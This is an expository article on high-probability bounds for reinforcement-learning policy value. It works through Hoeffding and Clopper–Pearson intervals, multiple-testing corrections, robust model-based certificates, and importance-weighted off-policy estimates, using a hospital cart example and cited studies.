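# High-probability bounds on policy value in reinforcement learning: when they are tight enough to support a safety decision

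## What a high-probability statement about a policy's value says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running a bad policy can cost money or hurt someone. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy as fields where people want to know a policy's quality before they run it. Any estimate from finite data can be wrong by chance, so a high-probability bound gives a limit on the policy's value with a stated level of confidence, such as "with 95% confidence, this policy is worth at least 0.8". Statisticians have had the basic tools since 1934 for counts of failures and since 1963 for averages. These tools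 give valid bounds for any amount of data, but the bounds are often too weak to support a decision, and researchers disagree about what to do then.

### States, actions and value

As an example, suppose a hospital cart has three steps to cross a corridor. The state at each step is either clear or busy, with equal probability regardless of the previous state. The cart has two actions, go and wait. If it goes, it always delivers its load when the corridor is clear, but when the corridor is busy it hits someone one time in ten and otherwise delivers. A delivery earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The episode ends after a delivery, a collision or the third step.

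The return is the total reward collected in one episode, so here it is 1 or 0. The value of a policy is its expected return. A bold policy that always goes at once has value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. A cautious policy that waits for a clear corridor fails only if the corridor is busy three times running, so its value is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Someone who does not know the odds has to estimate the value by running episodes and averaging the returns.

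The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, three for the cart. Many tasks have no natural end, so researchers discount their rewards, multiplying each reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, the cautious cart's value drops to about 0.83 because its deliveries often come late, while the bold cart's stays at 0.95. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, that discounting gives an endless task an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, and if each reward is at most 1, the discounted return is at most 100.

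Bounds are easiest to compare when returns lie between 0 and 1. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, scale returns to this range by subtracting the lowest possible return and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. Scaling hides the size of an error in the original units. If returns can run from 0 to 100, an error of 0.1 on the scaled return is an error of 10 on the original. The cart's returns need no scaling, and its values from here on are undiscounted.

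### Three forms of safety statement

The simplest form is a floor, which states that the policy's value is at least some number v, chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues build their algorithm around this form. The user picks the floor v and the failure probability δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy worth less than v is at most δ. If no candidate passes the algorithm's test, it returns no policy.

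Where something is already in service, such as last year's controller or the doctors' usual practice, the natural reference is its value and not an absolute number. The baseline form requires, again with probability at least 1 − δ, that

value of new policy ≥ value of baseline − ζ,

where ζ is the loss that the user will put up with. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) uses this version. Brunskill (2018), in *Lecture 12*, a Stanford course lecture, sets ζ to zero and puts the result side by side with the floor form. A recent example comes from robot teams: *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) accepts a policy with less communication if the evidence shows its success rate to be at most five percentage points below that of a reference with full information.

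The harmful-event form puts an upper bound of ε on the probability that an episode contains a specified harm, instead of bounding an average. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to test policies that a vendor delivers as closed software. It counts an episode as a failure if the policy fails its task or exceeds a safety budget, and it accepts the policy only if an upper bound on the failure rate is at most 0.05.

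A policy can pass one of these forms and fail another. Both carts meet a floor of 0.8 on value, but only the cautious one meets a 1% limit on collisions, since the bold cart collides in 5% of its episodes. If the hospital already runs the bold cart and someone proposes the cautious one, the proposal fails the baseline form with ζ = 0.05, because the cautious cart's value is 0.075 lower. The problem is that the reward treats a collision and a late delivery alike. Brunskill's lecture gives a more extreme example: one policy earns 10⁹ with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing; the other earns 999 or 1,000 with even odds. Their values are about 1,000 and 999.5, so a floor on value barely distinguishes them.

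Estimating the harmful-event form requires no new theory, because the probability of harm is the expected cost when every harmful episode has a cost of 1 and every other episode has a cost of 0.

### The draw of the data and the running of the policy

A harmful-event statement contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The failure probability δ limits how often the sampled data will produce a false bound. If a hundred teams each ran 150 fresh episodes of the same policy and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, their bounds would differ, and on average at most five would be false. The risk tolerance ε limits how often the policy may do harm when it runs. A policy that does harm in 1% of its episodes will have about 100 harmful episodes in 10,000. Collecting more data allows evaluators to make δ arbitrarily close to zero, but it does not reduce the number of harmful episodes.

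GS and colleagues explicitly separate the uncertainty of a finite sample, expressed as a confidence level, from the risk that the deployer accepts, expressed as a threshold. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses three levels. Under its theorem, with confidence 1 − δ over the sample, at least a 1 − α₁ share of the states are ones from which the next step stays safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

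Notation varies between papers. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses δ for the confidence level, so its δ of 0.95 corresponds to a δ of 0.05 in most other papers. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, write α for the failure probability.

Once the data are collected, whether the policy's value meets the required minimum is no longer a matter of chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore treat "this policy is safe" as a statement about what someone is justified in believing, given the data, rather than as a property of the policy.

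### Hoeffding's inequality

The most direct way to a bound is to run the policy itself for n independent episodes and average the returns. Wassily Hoeffding's theorem of 1963 is a concentration inequality, that is, a limit on how far a sample average can lie from the true mean. If every return lies between a and b, the chance that the average exceeds the value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives a lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

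value ≥ average return − (b − a) × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The subtracted term is the margin. With returns in [0, 1] and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so 150 episodes give a margin of √(3.0/300), or about 0.10. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold, to 0.01, takes a hundred times as many episodes, or about 15,000. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra episodes. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 while holding the margin at 0.10 increases the number needed from 150 to about 345. Jiang and Li state a two-sided version, which bounds the value both above and below. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which increases the margin at 150 episodes and δ = 0.05 from 0.10 to 0.11.

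The formula has no term for the number of states, the number of actions, or the horizon. An episode of a thousand steps in a world with a billion states still yields one return, and the size of the problem affects the bound only through the range of that return. When bounds on policy value become much looser as problems get larger, the cause is either that range or that the data did not come from running the policy.

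Brunskill's policy with the one-in-a-million prize shows why the bound has to depend on the range of possible returns. The policy's value is 1,000, but 99 out of 100 samples of 10,000 episodes would contain only zeros. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution within the range, so its bound has to be wide enough to cover this one.

### Counting failures exactly

When an episode can only succeed or fail, the count of failures follows a binomial distribution and there is no need to guard against every other shape. Clopper and Pearson's interval of 1934 uses this. Suppose that an evaluator has seen k failures in n episodes. For each possible failure rate p, the binomial formula gives the probability of k or fewer failures, and this probability falls as p rises. The upper limit is the p at which it has fallen to δ. (Software finds it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with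 parameters k + 1 and n − k.)

If the failure rate is p, the probability of n episodes with no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives an upper bound of p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so n clean episodes bound the failure rate by about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". With 150 clean episodes the bound is 2%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives only 10% from the same record. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean episodes, compared with about 15,000 using Hoeffding's inequality. A single failure raises the 299 to roughly 470.

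| Episodes run with the policy | Hoeffding margin, returns in [0, 1] | Upper limit on the failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.19 | 0.072 |
| 150 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.0030 |
| 15,000 | 0.010 | 0.00020 |

(One-sided, δ = 0.05 throughout.)

The exact interval also helps away from zero. Suppose the cautious cart delivers in 131 of 150 episodes, about the number expected from its true value. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.77 on its value, and Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.82. If the cart needs a value of at least 0.8 to go into service, it qualifies under the Clopper–Pearson bound but not under Hoeffding's.

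Comparisons with a baseline can benefit in the same way. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* runs both policies on the same scenarios, so a scenario where both succeed or both fail contributes nothing to the difference. It then puts Clopper–Pearson limits on the probabilities of a gain and of a loss. For a single comparison at δ = 0.05, 59 paired scenarios without a loss are enough to show that the new policy is at most five percentage points worse. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to differences between −1 and 1, would require about 2,400.

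Some approximations to the exact binomial interval, such as Wilson's, take less computation. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects the Wilson interval for a safety argument because its true coverage can drop below the stated level in finite samples, particularly when the rate is near 0 or 1. Safety work mostly concerns rates near 0. The exact method avoids this loss of coverage but gives a wider interval.

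### Many statements at once

A bound with δ = 0.05 can be false one time in twenty, and most evaluations use more than one bound. In the simplest case, described by Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes. Each test can wrongly pass a policy with probability δ, so the whole procedure can err with probability up to 2δ. The chances of error also add up over repeated rounds of improvement. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit on the chance of at least one error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, that limit reaches 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

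Both figures rely on the union bound, or Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their individual chances. The errors need not be independent. In a count from GS and colleagues, one of their policies drove a simulated car for 10,000 episodes. It missed its goal in 164 episodes and exceeded its safety budget in 300, for a sum of 464. Only 460 episodes had at least one of these faults, because four had both.

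To make m statements all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, an evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction, which gives each statement a failure probability of δ/m. Hoeffding's margin then contains ln(m/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), so it grows slowly with m. At δ = 0.05, covering 200 statements widens the margin about 1.7 times, and covering a million widens it about 2.4 times. A margin of 0.10 requires 150 episodes for a single statement, about 415 for each of 200 statements, and about 840 for each of a million. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 8.3 for 200 statements and 16.8 for a million.

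This is the effect of the union bound alone, and it assumes that each statement has its own n observations. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of sensor and action noise, with 10,000 new episodes for each combination. Correcting for nine settings widened their Hoeffding margins by a factor of 1.4. The nine settings also required 90,000 episodes per policy, a much larger burden that is unrelated to the correction. If all the statements use one fixed data set, some may rest on very few observations, and adjusting δ does not fix that.

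Even a logarithmic correction for testing several policies can change the decision in a close case. The policy for the simulated car failed in 4.6% of its episodes, under the 5% limit, but its corrected upper bound was 5.10%, so GS and colleagues rejected it. Tested alone at their 90% confidence, without the correction, it would have had an upper bound of about 4.88% and passed. Thomas and colleagues avoid the correction by using a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it once.

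### Vacuous and usable bounds

A valid bound can be uninformative. Badithela and colleagues point out that the interval from 0 to 1 is always valid for a success rate. A bound is vacuous when it rules out no more than this. Brunskill's lecture gives an extreme example from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The returns lay between 0 and 1, and the policy's true value was 0.19. With 100,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound millions below zero. The episodes came from a different policy, and to correct for this the method multiplies each return by an importance weight, a product of probability ratios. These weights can become enormous, which makes the range b − a enormous too. If the evaluator had run the policy itself for 100,000 episodes, the margin would have been 0.004.

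Data from the policy itself do not always rescue the bound, as GS and colleagues' reward figures show. Their Hoeffding margin was about 300 in most tests, which implies that they allowed for returns spread over a range of some 20,000. On a task with a simulated ant robot, a policy with a mean reward of 2,863 got a lower bound of 2,563, and that clears any floor up to 2,500. On a navigation task the best-behaved policy earned about 22 under mild noise and got a lower bound of −278, a guarantee that a policy earning nothing would meet as well. Yet the same 10,000 navigation episodes put the policy's failure rate at no more than 0.0352, well inside the 5% limit. The data were ample for the harmful-event form and useless for the floor form. (GS and colleagues describe the reward bound as the minimum reward that the agent would receive. It limits the mean, and single episodes can fall below it.)

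A bound is usable when it clears the decision's threshold with an amount of data that someone can collect. Steier's survey suggests that deployment may be warranted once the lower bound exceeds the current policy's value by a meaningful margin. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the policy's true value and the threshold. The cautious cart is worth 0.875. With a floor of 0.8, Hoeffding's margin has to shrink to 0.075, which takes about 270 episodes, and rather more for a comfortable chance of passing, since the sample average varies. With a floor of 0.87, the margin has to shrink to 0.005, which takes about 60,000 episodes.

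A simulator may run 60,000 episodes in an afternoon, but running that many on hardware is infeasible. Badithela and colleagues report that most studies of robot policies use 20 to 40 real trials, because each one takes time and labour. Thirty successes in thirty trials give a lower bound on the success rate of 0.78 by Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.90 by Clopper and Pearson's method. By pairing real trials with simulated ones, Badithela and colleagues obtained bounds of similar width with 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials, but that saving is far too small to make a margin of 0.01 achievable.

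## How bounds on every state-action pair become one safety statement

Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial interval both need episodes generated by the policy being evaluated. Often the only records come from another policy, and people want to avoid running the new one. The model-based approach therefore uses single steps as data. Each step records what followed one action in one state, which is useful whichever policy chose the action. An evaluator bounds the error for every state-action pair, considers all the models consistent with those bounds, and reports the policy's lowest value in any of them.

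The approach assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Tests on data can refute this Markov assumption but cannot prove it.

### Counting transitions

For each state-action pair, the evaluator counts the recorded visits and how often each possible next state, or successor, followed. Dividing each successor's count by the number of visits gives an estimated successor distribution. If the hospital cart has 1,000 records of waiting at a busy corridor, and the corridor was clear one step later in 500 of them, the estimate is 0.5 for clear and 0.5 for busy.

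Keeping these counts made a large practical difference in statistical model checking, which tests properties of probabilistic systems by simulating them. An earlier method with guarantees kept running bounds on the value of each pair but no transition counts. Even for a system of 12 states, it could have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) counted transitions instead and split the failure probability over them. Partly for that reason, its algorithm often gave reasonably precise bounds within minutes.

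In logged data, the number of visits to a state-action pair can depend on their outcomes. For example, if the logging controller abandons an action after its first bad outcome, the record of each abandoned action ends with that outcome, and a short record means it came early. A formula that assumes a fixed sample size does not apply to such a count.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) deal with this by fixing a budget of visits for each pair before looking at the data. They use exactly that many of the earliest outcomes and discard the rest. If a pair falls short of its budget, they assume nothing about it beyond the list of its possible successors. The statistics stay valid because the outcome of a visit cannot affect whether that visit falls within the budget.

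### Bounding the error of one estimated distribution

The usual measure of error is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. The distance between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.55) is 0.10. Half of it, 0.05, is the probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of successors.

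In 2003 Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published an inequality for this distance. For N independent draws from a distribution over k possible successors,

chance that the L1 error is at least β ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) × exp(−Nβ²/2).

The proof uses only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. An L1 error of β or more means that, for some set of successors, the true probability exceeds the observed frequency by at least β/2. For any one set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to exp(−2N(β/2)²), which equals exp(−Nβ²/2). Of the 2ᵏ sets of successors, the empty set and the full set always have zero error. Summing the bound over the others introduces the factor 2ᵏ − 2, for a total of (2ᵏ − 2)exp(−Nβ²/2). With two successors the factor is 2, and the result is the ordinary two-sided Hoeffding bound.

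A second union bound covers all the pairs. If there are R of them, each gets a failure probability of δ/R, and solving for β gives the radius

β = √( (2/N) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true successor distribution for every state-action pair then lies within that pair's radius of its estimate. The plausible models are those that satisfy all these limits, so the true model is among them with probability at least 1 − δ.

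The number of successors affects the radius more than the number of pairs does. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is about 0.69k, so the radius grows roughly as √(k/N). *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) allows every state as a successor of every pair, so the logarithm contains 2 raised to the number of states. Baheri and Wei instead ask an engineer to list what can follow each action. The guarantee fails if the list omits a possible successor, but extra entries only loosen the bound. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) gives tighter inequalities that help most when k is large. Some later analyses avoid the exponential term.

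### Finding the worst plausible model

There are infinitely many plausible models, so robust value iteration finds the worst value by working backwards from the end of the episode instead of checking each model. Ordinary value iteration computes the value of a state with m steps left from the values of its successors with m − 1 steps left. The robust version does the same, but for each state-action pair it uses the successor distribution within the radius that gives the lowest value. If it is computing the probability of harm, it uses the distribution that gives the highest probability.

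Finding that distribution is easy for L1 sets. The algorithm sorts the successor states by value and moves β/2 of probability from the best to the worst, or less if there is not that much to move. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* showed that, for a different family of sets, the whole robust calculation takes little more computing than the ordinary one.

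The cart example has four state-action pairs, going or waiting at a clear or a busy corridor, and each pair has two possible successors. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records of each pair and the estimates equal the true probabilities. At δ = 0.05 the radius is √(0.002 × ln 160), or about 0.10, so the worst model can shift 0.05 of probability in each pair. In that model, going at a clear corridor succeeds with probability 0.95 instead of 1, and the corridor is clear after a wait with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5.

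For the cautious cart at a busy corridor, the worst value is 0 with one step left, since waiting then ends the episode. With two steps left it is 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.43. With three it is 0.43 + 0.55 × 0.43, or about 0.66. At a clear corridor it is always 0.95. If we take as known that the cart is equally likely to start at a busy or a clear corridor, the guaranteed value is the average of 0.66 and 0.95, about 0.81, so the cart meets a floor of 0.8. The true value is 0.875.

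If the hospital could run the cautious cart, Hoeffding's inequality would give the same margin after about 310 episodes. The model needs more data, but it is worth using when nobody can run the new policy or when there are many policies to compare.

The recursion can use a different successor distribution for the same state-action pair at every step, so its worst case may be worse than under any single fixed set of probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui treat this as a relaxation. The problem with fixed but unknown probabilities appears hard to solve, so they let the probabilities change over time, which makes the worst-case cost at least as high. The resulting bound is still valid but can be loose. With discounting, the difference between the two worst-case costs vanishes as the horizon grows.

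### Why the errors add up to about Tβ

The final error depends on how one-step errors combine over an episode. The argument is simplest for the probability of harm within T steps, because every value then lies between 0 and 1.

In one step, the worst distribution in the set shifts at most β/2 of the estimate's probability from some successors to others. Successor values differ by at most 1, so this shift raises the computed risk by at most β/2. The estimate may differ from the truth by the same amount, which adds at most another β/2. One step of the robust calculation therefore exceeds one step of the true calculation by at most β.

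Let e(m) be the largest excess in any state with m steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to estimate, so e(0) = 0. Each additional step adds at most β, so e(m) ≤ e(m − 1) + β, and with T steps left the excess is at most Tβ. Baheri and Wei prove this for their certificates, where β is the largest radius among the pairs that the policy can reach. For the cart the limit is 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, although the guaranteed value was only 0.07 below the true one.

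This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to relate errors in a model to errors in value. When rewards accumulate over the episode, one step to the wrong state can lose all the remaining reward. If each of H steps can earn up to 1 and the rewards are known, the standard lemma bounds the error in value by βH(H − 1)/4. This bound grows with the square of the horizon, or linearly if the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

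The linear sum overstates the error because the standard proof counts the same misplaced probability again at every step, although it can go wrong only once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the overlap between the two models' state distributions. If the models differ by at most β in L1 distance at each step, the distributions keep at least a 1 − β/2 share of their overlap per step, and so at least (1 − β/2)ᵗ after t steps. With γ = 0.99, exact rewards of at most 1, and β = 0.02, the old lemma bounds the value error at 99 out of a possible 100, and the new one bounds it at about 50.

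No general argument can give a tighter bound than that. Lobel and Parr construct a world that stays forever in a state with reward 1, and a model of it that at each step has a small probability of moving to a state with reward 0. The error in value then equals their bound exactly. Any tighter bound has to use information about the particular world, as robust value iteration does.

### One bound for every policy

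A bound for one fixed policy does not cover a policy chosen because it looks good in the data, since that choice favours policies whose values happened to be overestimated. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by setting aside part of the data for a final test. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for bounds that hold for all policies at once. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate has a true value within 2ε of the best policy's.

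The set of plausible models gives such a bound without extra work. Whether every true successor distribution lies within its radius depends only on the data and the world, not on the policy. When they all do, the true world is in the set, so the worst value over the set is a valid bound for any policy, even one chosen using the same data. For example, the four sets for the cart guarantee 0.81 for the cautious cart and about 0.90 for the bold cart, and both guarantees hold together at δ = 0.05 without a correction for making two.

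The alternative is a union bound over policies, but a world with 40 states and five actions in each has 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add that samples used to check one finished policy do not certify another. They build one confidence set for each state-action pair, using a distance other than L1, and reuse it at every time step and for every candidate policy.

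A bound that holds for every policy at once requires more data than a bound for one fixed policy. Yin and colleagues interpret the simulation lemma as a bound on every policy and find that the number of episodes it requires grows as H⁴S², with H steps per episode and S states. For the same accuracy and equally thorough data, the number required for one fixed policy grows as H².

A shared set of models also allows a fairer comparison with a baseline, because both policies can be evaluated in the same model. The common test requires the new policy's worst value to beat the baseline's best value, even though those values may come from different models. When the sets are wide, even the baseline can fail this test against itself. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the same uncertain state affects both policies. The better policy is worth exactly 1 more than the baseline in each plausible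 model, but it fails the test because its worst value is −9 and the baseline's best value is 10.

Comparing the two policies inside each model solves this, but Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They approximate it by assuming that the model makes no errors about the baseline's own actions, which the data usually cover best. Other researchers stopped optimizing for the worst model. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier experiments had found this approach too conservative, and builds on SPIBB, a method that departs from the baseline only at state-action pairs with enough samples.

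### A grid where the true risk is known

Baheri and Wei tested the whole construction on a seven-by-seven grid, which is small enough for them to compute the true answer. The central block of nine cells is unsafe. A controller starts in one corner and heads for the opposite one. Its moves slip with probability 0.16, and an episode lasts at most 16 steps. The controller can also halt, which ends the episode safely.

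The shield under test is a list of the actions permitted in each cell. The certificate is an upper bound on the probability that a controller that takes only these actions ever enters the unsafe block. Robust value iteration computes it by assuming the worst permitted action and the worst plausible model, so the bound holds for every such controller. Without a shield, the worst controller enters the block almost surely.

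The logs hold 12,000 episodes of 16 steps, or 192,000 transitions, spread over about 200 state-action pairs. Each pair gets 672 samples, 70% of an even share. For a pair with three possible successors and δ = 0.05, the radius is √((2/672) × ln(6 × 200/0.05)), or about 0.17. If every state counted as a possible successor, the radius would be about twice as large.

Sixteen steps at 0.17 add up to about 2.8, which is vacuous as a limit on the excess of a probability. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument hardly helps, since the excess could still be as large as 0.95. The true model and the worst plausible one can each lie 0.17 from the estimate, on opposite sides, so they keep at least 83% of their overlap per step, or about 5% after sixteen steps.

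Baheri and Wei computed certificates that average 0.074, while the true worst-case risk, from the most harmful permitted behaviour under the real probabilities, averages 0.008.

Much of the difference between 2.8 and 0.074 comes from how much the successors differ in risk. The Tβ argument treats every step as though one successor meant certain harm and another certain safety, while robust value iteration uses the computed risk of each successor. Suppose a move reaches the intended cell with estimated probability 0.84 and slips to either side with probability 0.08 each. The worst-case model can move about 0.087 of probability between successors. If one of the side cells is unsafe and the other two successors carry no risk, the computed risk doubles from 0.08 to about 0.17. If the three successors carry risks of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the same shift adds less than 0.001. Most of the grid is like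 the second case once the shield forbids moves towards the block.

The shield also keeps the certificates low, however poor the data. Baheri and Wei's algorithm begins with every action permitted and forbids one at a time until the certificate is at most 0.10. With only 2,500 episodes, the budget is 140 samples per pair and the radius for three successors is about 0.38, yet the average certificate is 0.076. With this little data, the algorithm forbids more actions, and the true risk falls to 0.002.

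| Logged episodes | Samples per pair | Radius, three successors | Average certificate | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 140 | 0.38 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 672 | 0.17 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

(Budgets and radii follow from Baheri and Wei's formulas, with R = 200 and δ = 0.05. They report the certificates and risks as averages over 100 data sets.)

Baheri and Wei isolated the effect of data by keeping one shield fixed and recomputing its certificate from different amounts of data. The shield was built from 12,000 episodes, which gave a certificate of 0.072 against a true worst-case risk of 0.009. With 3,000 episodes the certificate was 0.189, which would have failed the limit of 0.10, and with 120,000 it was 0.023. Forty times as much data therefore cut the excess over the true risk by a factor of about thirteen, whereas the usual square-root rate would give about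 six. One likely reason is that a controller some distance from the block needs several unlucky steps to reach it, so the pessimism in several estimates multiplies, and the combined excess shrinks faster than the pessimism in any one estimate.

Even then, the certified risk is about nine times the true risk. The risk would be as high as the certified figure only if every estimate that matters were wrong by the full radius in the direction of the unsafe block. Independent errors rarely all do this, but the guarantee has to cover the case in which they do.

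To check the stated confidence, Baheri and Wei drew 100 independent data sets at each of the two sizes, built a new shield from each, and computed its true worst-case risk. In every case the risk was below both the certificate and the limit of 0.10. With no failures in 100 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, which is consistent with the stated 5%. The real failure rate is probably much lower still, because the certificates are so far above the true risk.

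Much of the shield's caution comes from the fixed budgets. The shield built from 12,000 episodes forbids 50.5% of the state-action pairs outside the unsafe block, but it would forbid 25.5% if the method could use all the samples it discards. With 2,500 episodes, an average of 1.5 of the 200 pairs fell short of their budgets, and the certificate had to treat their outcomes as unknown. For existing logs, where someone may have seen the counts before setting a budget, Baheri and Wei recommend using either a held-out part of the data or a confidence sequence, which is a bound that stays valid at every sample size at once.

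## The view that only exact bounds should license deployment

Baheri and Wei's certificates for the grid lay well above the true risk, but each has a proof that holds for any amount of data. Some researchers think this trade-off is right whenever a bad policy could do real damage. They would keep the old policy unless the data support a lower bound on the new policy's value that clears the required floor. That bound must hold with the probability the user chose, without relying on unproven approximations.

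*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method of this kind, and Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), defends the approach at length. The argument is that users have reason to doubt the new policies that algorithms propose, because the algorithms depend on settings, such as step sizes, that take expertise and luck to get right. Estimating a new policy's value from another policy's data does not remove the doubt, because such estimates vary widely from one data set to the next. A bound with δ = 0.05 reduces the doubt to a level the user chose in advance, but only if the chance of error is really at most 0.05.

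Thomas separates exact methods, which keep the error rate at or below δ without extra assumptions, from approximate ones, whose error rate is only roughly δ. With an approximate method, the user no longer controls the risk. Measuring that risk would usually require running the new policy many times, which the bound was meant to avoid.

### Importance-weighted returns

The model-based approach needs enough records of every state-action pair that matters. Thomas and colleagues use whole episodes instead. They multiply each episode's return by its importance weight, the probability of the recorded actions under the evaluation policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. This gives more weight to episodes that the evaluation policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy, and zero weight to episodes that it would never produce.

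Suppose the hospital wants to know the value of the cautious cart from the logs of a cart that tossed a coin at every step to choose between going and waiting. The coin gives each action a probability of 0.5 and the cautious cart gives each action a probability of 1 or 0, so each step multiplies the weight by 2 or 0. Only three kinds of episode have a weighted return above zero.

| Recorded episode | Probability in the logs | Weighted return | Product |
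|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, go | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Busy, wait; clear, go | 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Busy, wait; busy, wait; clear, go | 1/64 | 8 | 0.125 |

The products add up to 0.875, exactly the cautious cart's value, although the cautious cart never ran.

The reason is that the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for states and rewards. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels from the ratio, so the importance weight equals the ratio of the probabilities of the whole episode. Write P_b(τ) and P_e(τ) for the probability of episode τ under the behaviour and evaluation policies, and R(τ) for its return. The expected weighted return is

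Σ P_b(τ) × [P_e(τ) / P_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P_e(τ) × R(τ),

which is the value of the evaluation policy. The average weighted return is therefore an unbiased estimate of that value. The evaluator needs to know how likely the behaviour policy was to take each recorded action, but needs no model of the environment.

The cancellation assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action that the evaluation policy might take. If it never takes one of those actions, episodes with that action are missing from the logs and from the sum. Since scaled returns are never negative, the omission can only lower the average, and Thomas and colleagues prove that a lower bound on value remains valid. An upper bound on harm may not, because the missing episodes could be the harmful ones. An evaluator can avoid this problem by instead putting a lower bound on the probability of a harmless episode.

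In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) sought further certainty by having a computer check the proof that the estimate is unbiased and that Hoeffding's interval around it holds. They wrote the proof in HOL4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Earlier proofs by hand covered policies with discrete actions and policies with continuous ones. Theirs also covers mixtures, such as an insulin dose with random variation up to a fixed maximum. Their motivation was medical, as a single severe episode of low blood sugar triples the five-year mortality of a person with type 1 diabetes. They left the software that computes the bound for future work, so a programming error could still produce a false bound.

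### Four bounds on the same average

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one data set, and the weights make this more likely. The cart's return is at most 1, but its weighted return can be as high as 8. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range, so the evaluator needs 64 times as many episodes for the same margin. A margin of 0.075, enough for the cautious cart to meet a floor of 0.8, takes about 17,000 logged episodes, compared with about 270 episodes of running the cart itself.

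Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for weighted returns that pile up at the two ends of their range. In practice most are zero or small. The empirical Bernstein inequality, in Maurer and Pontil's version of 2009, takes account of this through the sample variance V. Its margin is

√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where b is the largest possible weighted return. Here b appears over n rather than over √n, so its effect fades much faster. For the cart, V is about 2.2 and the margin falls to 0.075 at about 4,600 episodes.

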